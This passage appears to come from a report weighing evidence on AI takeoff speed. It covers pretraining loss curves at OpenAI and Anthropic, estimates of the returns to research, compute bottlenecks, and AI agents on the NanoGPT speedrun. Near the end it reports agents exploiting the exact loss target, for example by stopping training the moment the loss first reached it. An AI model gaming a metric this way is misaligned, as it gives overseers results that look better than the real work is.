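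The individual models fit the backlog explanation less well. The news aggregator gentic.news identifies Spud as GPT-5.5 and reports that it had a new architecture and a new mix of data. Yet Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Two years of research brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached, perhaps with a smaller and cheaper model. Most of the fall came after Spud, and if the backlog explanation is right, that later fall must have come mainly from the larger runs. A design change may also have helped. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This extra computation before each prediction could lower the loss once, without any lasting change in the pace of research.

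**Data and measurement.** Better data can improve a model as much as better design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a more specific worry about OpenAI's figures. The test text is code, and recent models train on more code, so the loss on code could fall quickly while other abilities improved at the old pace.

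Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were closely correlated, which offers some reassurance that loss on code reflects loss on other text. But none of the models came from OpenAI, and the test used public text. A single company's code repeats names and habits, so a model trained on more of it would predict even the held-out files better. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and has not published losses on any other text.

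The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Main cause | OpenAI's loss in 2027 | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven research | Keeps falling at the new pace, or faster | Large gains at constant training compute; similar breaks at companies that use AI as heavily |
| More compute | Slows once the spare hardware is in use | The newest models lie on the old curve of loss against compute |
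| Backlog | Slows once the accumulated ideas are in use | No such break at a company whose pretraining never stalled |
| More code, or overlap with the test text | Slows once the mix of data settles | A smaller break on books, web pages or other companies' code |

OpenAI's best released model would have a loss of about 0.61 in November 2027 at the new pace, and about 0.70 at the average pace since GPT-4o. That gap should be easy to see if OpenAI keeps publishing and does not slow down on purpose. Pachocki released the data to propose that companies agree on limits to their loss, and Anthropic has already postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Kaplan adds that under such a limit a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. If companies adopt limits, a slower fall in loss could mean either that the backlog is used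 up or that companies are deliberately pausing.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic makes a useful comparison. Its staff also rely heavily on AI, so if AI-driven research caused most of OpenAI's break, Anthropic should have one of similar size at about the same time. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published the company's own loss curve. 机器之心 lists these values among others:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
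| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two companies' numbers look very different because each measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

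Anthropic's curve has at most a mild break. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. This comparison probably overstates the change, because every earlier point is a released model and release can come months after training. An unreleased model from August already had a loss of 0.238, almost as low as that of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. Among the unreleased models alone, the loss did fall quickly, by about 0.05 a year between August and November, but there are only three of them.

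Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an update in which METR reached a similar view. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR suggests this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

This favours a cause specific to OpenAI. Between mid-2024 and autumn 2026, the two companies made similar progress overall. OpenAI's loss fell by 16 percent from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they were measured on different texts, but the backlog explanation predicts this pattern of similar total progress, with Anthropic improving steadily and OpenAI mostly at the end. If both also benefited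 from AI-driven research, Anthropic's curve suggests that this research at most doubled their pace.

Anthropic's improvement probably did not come from enormous training runs. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and often far less. Much of the gain must therefore have come from better methods and data. AI may have helped find them, but the loss had already fallen from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and June 2024, when AI could contribute little to research.

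### What loss leaves out

Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break at the corresponding time, although one might expect benchmark scores to rise much faster if OpenAI's models became better predictors seven times as fast.

Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning can raise scores without changing the loss. Kaplan illustrates this by setting OpenAI's published losses beside the same models' AECI scores. Faisal gives the figures:

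| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3's ECI score is 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower because it lacks o3's reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss but score 130 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Among the models Ivanov tested, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models, so roughly half of the progress did not show up in the loss.

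A flat loss from 2023 to 2025 was thus compatible with rapid progress, and a steep fall in 2026 does not necessarily mean faster progress overall. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and the AECI score rose from 149 to 176.4. That is about 17 points a year, close to the pace of the best models since reasoning training began. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which had reasoning training, the loss fell by only 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that ratio, the later fall should have added about 50 points, even with no further gains from reinforcement learning, but the score rose by only 27. One pair of models is a poor basis for a ratio, but the shortfall suggests either that the fall in loss on OpenAI's code overstates the general improvement or that gains from later training slowed down.

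Three METR researchers proposed a version of the second possibility on 5 December, in a research note that Techkoll summarises. Benchmark scores depend on both how well a model predicts text and how well it uses a long written answer to work through a problem. Progress in using long answers could have raised OpenAI's scores while the loss stayed flat, and progress in prediction could have become the main source of gains in 2026. METR presents this as a possible explanation that has had less review than its reports.

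If it is right, OpenAI shifted its progress from one part of training to another. This would resemble the single speed-up that nostalgebraist found in each company's capability scores. A feedback loop strong enough to drive a takeoff should eventually speed up total progress, whichever part of training a company focuses on.

### How much the break should count

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's data should make people more confident that AI progress is accelerating and will continue to accelerate. Davidson (2026), discussing Anthropic's recent progress in *Updates from METR report*, argues that any such speed-up, whether or not AI caused it, suggests an intelligence explosion is more likely once AI does all the research. If AI caused the speed-up, then AI contributes more to research than he had thought, and if it didn't, then ordinary research effort yields more progress than he had thought. An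 intelligence explosion requires both that AI contributes a lot to research and that research yields a lot of AI progress.

This argument does not apply if the acceleration came from a backlog, meaning that researchers put in the effort during 2024 and 2025 and the results appeared late. In that case, comparing 2026's gains with 2026's effort alone would overestimate what research yields, just as the same comparison for 2025 would have underestimated it. The argument also does not apply if the acceleration came from a jump in compute, because a software intelligence explosion has to happen with hardware held fixed.

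The likelihood ratio therefore depends mostly on how probable it is that AI-driven research was the main cause. Suppose that ordinary causes (backlogs, compute and changes in data) are equally likely to produce such a break under fast and slow takeoff, which gives a ratio of 1. Suppose also that an AI-driven break of this size, by this date, is twice as probable under fast takeoff. This second ratio is not much above 1 because, although a steep speed-up within months fits fast takeoff better, slow takeoff also predicts that AI will speed up research early. If *p* is the probability that the cause was ordinary, given slow takeoff and the observed data, the overall ratio is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 2.

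| Probability of an ordinary cause | Ratio if an AI-driven break favours fast takeoff by 2 | Ratio if it favours fast takeoff by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

A probability of 75 to 90 percent seems reasonable for the ordinary causes combined. The most likely are the backlog and the larger runs that followed it. The break is several times too large for a plausible AI speed-up, and it follows a known stall. Anthropic's curve has at most a mild version of it, and benchmark scores have no such break. OpenAI's choice to publish matters less than it otherwise would, because Pachocki acknowledges that the data help competitors. However, a dramatic curve also suited his case for limits.

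On these assumptions, the 2026 break favours fast over slow takeoff by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25, or up to 1.5 if an AI-driven break is taken to be three times as probable under fast takeoff. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's graph and gave the ordinary causes a probability of 25 percent would have put the factor at 1.75 or more. The break is about equally strong evidence against persistent bottlenecks. If that view rules out an AI-driven break, the break favours slow takeoff over it by a factor of 1/*p*, or 1.1 to 1.3. Multiplying either factor in full by the one for capability scores would count some evidence twice, because both reflect the same improvements at the same two companies.

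## Algorithmic progress and whether research needs ever more computing power

A software intelligence explosion has to come from better algorithms and data, because hardware and human staff stay fixed. Researchers measure these gains as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's best model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Records of past efficiency and research effort give some idea of whether these gains could sustain themselves once AI does the research. It is less clear whether AI could keep improving efficiency without ever more compute for experiments.

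### Why the returns to research must exceed one

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research effort produces new ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then, leaving out a constant, the rate of progress is:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

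g_A = R^λ × A^(−β)

More effort raises this growth rate, and past success lowers it. On a steady path the two effects cancel, which requires λ × g_R = β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of effort. The ratio of the exponents is the returns to research, r:

r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate the two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If effort had only doubled each year for the same efficiency gains, r would be ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. If effort had quadrupled each year, r would be 0.79.

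One is the threshold above which progress accelerates once AI does all the research. When AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above one, λ is larger than β, and each gain in efficiency speeds up the next. If r is one, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If r is below one, progress slows even though the research workforce keeps expanding.

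Takeoff may not be fast even if r is above one, because progress can accelerate gradually. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent doublings of training efficiency have, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The table applies the same method to other values of r, with β set to one.

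| Returns to research (r) | Time from full automation until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | Never, because progress slows down |
| 1.07 | 7 years |
| 1.2 | 2.6 years |
| 1.4 | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 9 months |

An r of 1.9 would be consistent with a fast takeoff, and an r of 1.07 with a slow one. All the times would be shorter if full automation suddenly added millions of AI researchers, because the first doubling would take less than 4.5 months. They would be longer if r fell along the way, and physical limits must eventually push it below one.

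### Published estimates

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli lists the paper's range for r alongside several other estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* covers both vision and language models.

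| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

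The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some cover 90 percent of the uncertainty and others 95 percent. Four of the six include values both above and below one. The language model estimate is the most favourable to an explosion, and it comes from the most relevant field. But Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each field. Chan and colleagues point out that this misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also contributed. If the number of those people grew at a different rate from the number counted, the estimate of r is wrong.

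The growth rate of efficiency is uncertain too. The standard source is a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval implies that efficiency grew between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold a year. If effort tripled each year, r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7.

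Such studies usually attribute to algorithms whatever improvement extra compute does not explain. This can mislead because the models with the most compute also tended to be the most efficient. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might cut the estimated gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period by a factor of ten. Other estimates are higher because they include improvements made after pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

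How fast research effort grew depends on whose work produced the efficiency gains. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by staff growth at leading AI companies and gets an r of 1.07. Research and engineering staff in the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year, which would give an r above 4. If research effort also includes experimental compute, which accounts for about two thirds of the spending, effort grew faster than staff did and r falls to 0.8.

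That last adjustment is especially important for assessing whether a software explosion is possible. Companies acquired much more compute over the same years, and some of the efficiency gains must have come from the extra experiments this allowed. Dividing all the gains by growth in staff therefore overstates how much the staff contributed.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires fast enough growth in both efficiency and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. He calculates the returns to each separately. For efficiency, he wanted to measure the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance, since that determines how many AI researchers can be run. His main evidence is the price of running open models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold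 and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Much of that came from better hardware, changes in pricing and extra training to make models cheaper to run. On the science questions, better algorithms alone cut the price about 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

Because that figure comes from a few models over a short period, he gave it half the weight and divided the rest equally among three estimates based on training. The first is Ho and colleagues' figure for language models, and the second covers image recognition. The third, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), includes only improvements that help equally at every scale. Dividing each estimate by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives very different values of r.

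| Efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language model pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Running language models | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |

For capability, he started from the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023, attributing 46 percent of it to software and the rest to compute. He then used the human completion times of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

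A smaller human share raises the limit on total research output. The size of the increase depends on how well progress on one task can make up for slow progress on another. If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, halving the human share doubles the limit. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes, halving the share raises the limit about sixfold. The capability returns are therefore high, at 3.45 on his central assumptions.

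He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its uncertainty distribution. The efficiency returns had a median of 1.07 and a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns had a median of 2.01 and an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Their median was well below 3.45 because most of the uncertainty about the inputs lies on the low side. Efficiency returns exceeded one in 56 percent of simulations, and capability returns in 85 percent. Both exceeded one in the 49 percent of simulations that ended in an explosion.

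Tadepalli's simulations produce an intelligence explosion 49 percent of the time when he chooses the inputs to span the published evidence. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on how he weights the evidence. For example, dropping the estimate of scale-independent improvements would raise his central value for efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.26. Some of his growth rates also come from different years.

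His sensitivity analysis is more useful than the total. It shows how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear, on average, if someone learned the exact value of one input.

| Input | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 45% |
| Growth of research labour | 11% |
| Share of research work in long tasks | 2% |
| How well tasks substitute for one another | 2% |
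| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | About 0% |

None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Learning exactly how fast the time horizon is growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty. METR has already measured that growth fairly precisely, and capability is seldom the obstacle, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of simulations. If the model is roughly right, time-horizon growth, the most closely watched trend in AI, is of very little use for predicting whether an explosion will happen. Efficiency growth matters most, but AI companies publish hardly any data on it.

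The model assumes that some research always needs people, so it does not describe what happens after full automation. It also treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as just a more efficient worker, although many fast-takeoff forecasts depend on such judgement.

### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

An AI workforce of millions would still need hardware to test its ideas, but it might manage with existing hardware by choosing better experiments and learning more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is above one, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if σ is below one, the shortage eventually limits progress however much labour there is.

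A σ below one limits how much labour can achieve. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which adding unlimited superintelligent researchers today would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight, a σ of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to a factor of two, and a σ of zero would allow none.

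Even a limited speed-up could be dramatic. At 30 times the current pace, a year's progress would take about twelve days. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find, but by that point AI might already be far beyond human ability. A mild compute bottleneck can therefore prevent a self-sustaining explosion and still allow a fast takeoff.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and compute for the research they want to do. If so, their choices follow this rule:

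compute per employee = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is zero, companies keep using the same amount of compute per employee. If σ is 2.58, they use about six times as much.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and companies responded by using far more of it per person. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, so an explosion is possible if r is above one.

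The second estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with staff.

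The estimates conflict because they rest on different assumptions about how large a model researchers need to test on. Testing on a small model costs less every year, while testing on a model nearly as large as the largest costs more. Which estimate is more relevant depends on how well small tests predict what will work in large models.

The data cannot settle which is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Because the second calculation adjusts for training compute, it removes nearly all the variation in their research compute figures, and its estimate depends mainly on changes in headcount. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went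 to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A different constant ratio would not change σ, but if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

The first estimate also has a problem, because adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the answer completely. That addition should have made little difference if the estimate's description of research was correct. This is a reason to take the bottleneck seriously, but not to accept a σ of zero.

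A common reply is that better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Experiments then keep pace with researchers, and an explosion again requires only that r exceeds one. But this depends on researchers being able to learn what they need from models of a fixed quality. If they must test ideas at close to the size of the best model, better algorithms do not let fixed hardware run more tests, because the best model uses those algorithms too. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

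In the intermediate case, where σ is exactly one, labour contributes only in proportion to its share of research spending. If that share is one third, r has to exceed three when effort includes both labour and compute. The corresponding estimate above was 0.8.

### Gains that depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT raise a different doubt about past estimates. They asked which inventions had produced the roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older type of network, although multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

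The researchers then trained models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which was standard before 2017. With ten times as much compute, the part of the loss that training can remove fell by about 19 percent for transformers and 14 percent for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. It needed about 1/8 of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about 1/29 to reach a better one.

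Extending these trends to the compute of 2023 accounts for most of the historical gain.

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help about equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All combined | 3,360-fold |

The benefit of the first two changes depends on the amount of compute used, and together they account for 88 percent of the total efficiency gain, measured logarithmically. For someone with very little compute, efficiency improved only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved in a decade.

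These results mean that a steady rise in measured efficiency may come from more compute, without any new discoveries. If a company builds a series of modern models with the same algorithms but more compute each year, their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

If so, past estimates of r are too high for a world in which compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple formulas for capability, C, in terms of algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

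C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability under both formulas, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 gives 100,000 under the first formula but still 10,000 under the second, because the hardware is too small to use the better algorithms. Under the second formula, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms without producing more capable AI until someone built more data centres. They might also fail to recognise these discoveries, since the best ideas can look unimpressive in small tests.

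Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply. Companies may have found algorithms that need scale because they expected to have it. Unlike some academic laboratories, they had little reason to look for methods that work best with limited compute. If hardware stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a strong incentive to look for such methods, and forecasts based on past progress would underestimate what they could find.

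Some evidence supports this. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress alone cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so matching it does not require a large budget. In their small-model experiments, Patel and Han also found a 12-fold gain from newer data, the effect of which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Improvements that help at every scale have probably been much larger than 2.6-fold, at least since 2019.

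The main result is also uncertain because it extrapolates from test runs of roughly 10^16 to 10^17 arithmetic operations to the roughly 10^22 assumed for 2023. If the measured difference between the trends for transformers and LSTMs is wrong by a quarter, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. It is good evidence that some of the largest past gains depended on scale, but the exact share is much less certain, and future gains need not follow the same pattern.

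### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, outline an experiment in which an AI company would randomly assign different amounts of staff and experimental compute to its research teams, then compare their progress.

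Randomly assigning staff and compute to research teams would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, in which staff, compute and model size all grew together. Suppose one team gets twice the usual staff, another gets twice the usual compute, and a third gets both. If only the third team makes more progress than normal, labour and compute cannot replace each other. If the first team makes nearly as much progress as the third, extra labour can largely make up for fixed compute.

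Such a trial would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper, and closer to what would happen in a software explosion. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers could only offer opinions, but they know the work far better than outsiders do.

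The trial would need to include models of several sizes, because an idea that succeeds in a small model may fail in a large one. It would also need to last long enough for teams to adapt. A team that loses half its compute for a month will probably run fewer of its usual experiments, while one that expects the shortage to continue might develop methods that need less compute. A short trial could therefore make the compute bottleneck look worse than it is.

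Companies could also provide evidence without any new experiment by reporting, as Chan and colleagues ask, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than staff numbers. If so, dividing efficiency growth by staff growth now overstates r.

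### How much this evidence favours either view

The published estimates of r favour different takeoff speeds. Suppose that r is 1.9 if takeoff will be fast and 1.2 if it will be slow, and that the published ranges correctly describe the errors. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.44, which favours slow takeoff. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models has a ratio of about 2.5, which favours fast takeoff. Taken together, the two estimates provide almost no evidence for either speed.

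The evidence about compute slightly favors slow takeoff. If progress depends on hardware that takes years to build, it is hard to compress into months, though it could still accelerate over several years. A fast takeoff could also begin with a single discovery. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most algorithmic progress to one invention, the transformer, as Yudkowsky might have expected. But the transformer did not cause a sudden leap, because its advantage was modest at small scale and grew as companies bought more compute.

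A reasonable estimate of this evidence's likelihood ratio for fast over slow takeoff is 0.7 to 1. The evidence favours persistent bottlenecks over fast takeoff somewhat more, perhaps by a factor of 1.5, because that view most clearly predicts that progress depends on growing compute. Both figures are close to one because the main estimates of σ contradict each other and the efficiency data are poor. Most of the data predate 2024, so this evidence overlaps little with the accelerations in capability scores and pretraining loss.

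## Tests of AI doing research

Estimates of the returns to research are based on research done mostly by people. Giving AI a research problem and comparing its results with human ones tests more directly whether it could sustain its own progress. AI agents, which are models that run programs and work through many steps on their own, can already find improvements to AI training. The speed of takeoff depends partly on whether agents keep finding improvements as companies spend more on them, and whether those improvements still help in the largest models.

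For RE-Bench (2024), the set of seven day-long research tasks in METR's forecasting survey, Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. AI agents outperformed people when both had little time, but not when both had more. In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, METR (2026) describes the same pattern for most tasks today, but says it could change.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. The original model has 124 million parameters, and contestants may change its design and almost everything about how it trains. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

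Every record includes its code and a description of the idea. A researcher at METR used Claude to help classify all 77 records by depth for *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026).

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters |
| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field | Giving each layer extra information about pairs of tokens |
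| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the amount of text per training step in three stages |
| Shallow | A software upgrade or a changed setting | Installing a newer version of a standard library |

Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5. The researcher also classified records by origin. Ideas that contributors imported sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted by a factor of 3, and ideas they invented by a factor of 1.6.

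Most of the gain came from fairly routine work, so these figures could make AI research look easier to automate than it is. The first 20 records mostly caught up with published research, and only one was an invention, compared with about a third of the later records. The speedrun also does not count the effort of inventing the imported ideas.

By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One saved about 1.2 percent of the training time and another about 0.9 percent, whereas Muon had saved 21 percent early in the contest. One of the agents noticed that the program had been silently ignoring a setting for months, which no contestant had spotted. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but they looked much like recent human ones. If four in five recent human records were also shallow or moderate, four human records chosen at random would all be shallow or moderate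 41 percent of the time, so four AI records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas than people.

The speedrun has other limits as evidence. The models may have read the contestants' code, or the papers behind it, during training. The record also leaves out failed attempts, so nobody outside the teams knows how many runs the AI contributions required, how much they cost or how closely people directed them. Methods that work in a model this small may also not help in one a thousand times larger. One human-invented method, Muon, did transfer, and developers of large models such as Kimi K2 have adopted it.

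### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR ran agents on the speedrun to account for the missing costs and failures. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people would for the same money, and above it the agent achieves less.

The calculation needs a price for human progress. Two leading contestants estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8 percent faster. That is 14 hours for each 1 percent. Claude's estimates of the effort behind every record, scaled up to match the interviews, gave 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500. If *f(x)* is the percentage improvement an agent finds with *x* dollars, its expenditure horizon is the value of *x* at which:

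f(x) = x / 2,500

METR tested six models, giving each up to $10,000 and five days, with 32 chips for experiments. The models started from record 78. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the results again. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 percent faster. People would have achieved a speedup of about 4 percent for $10,000.

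METR then asked the contest's maintainer to review the two newest models' work, Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's. He would have accepted about 70 percent of their ideas, but these accounted for only 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected ideas exploited the exact loss target, for example by stopping training as soon as the loss first reached it. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. METR's *Notes* describe a similar result in ordinary programming, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a coding benchmark's tests.

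The horizon is very sensitive to the price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 estimate leaves out background reading and time spent thinking about ideas, so the true cost may well be higher and the horizons may be too short. The agents also spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary, although METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the total gain by much. The measure covers only AI working alone, and people working with AI could do better than either alone. The measure also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

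As human contestants cut the training time from 3 minutes to 1.5, each further 1 percent reduction took about the same amount of labour. If ideas had been getting harder to find, the labour needed should have risen. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Both findings favour a software intelligence explosion, but they come from models that train in minutes, where experiments need very little compute. METR doubts that the labour needed would stay constant over a wider range.

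### Why AI's gains level off

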